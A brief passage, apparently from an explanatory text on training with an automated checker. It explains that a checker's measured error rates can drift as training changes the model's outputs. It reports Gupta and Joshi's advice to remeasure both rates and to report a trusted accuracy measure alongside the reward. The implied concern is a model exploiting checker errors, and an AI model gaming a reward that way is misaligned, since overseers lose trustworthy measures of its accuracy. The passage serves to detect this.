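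An audit done before training can also go out of date, because s and t depend on the answers the model writes, and training changes those answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's outputs at the start and end of training and reporting a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the checker's reward.
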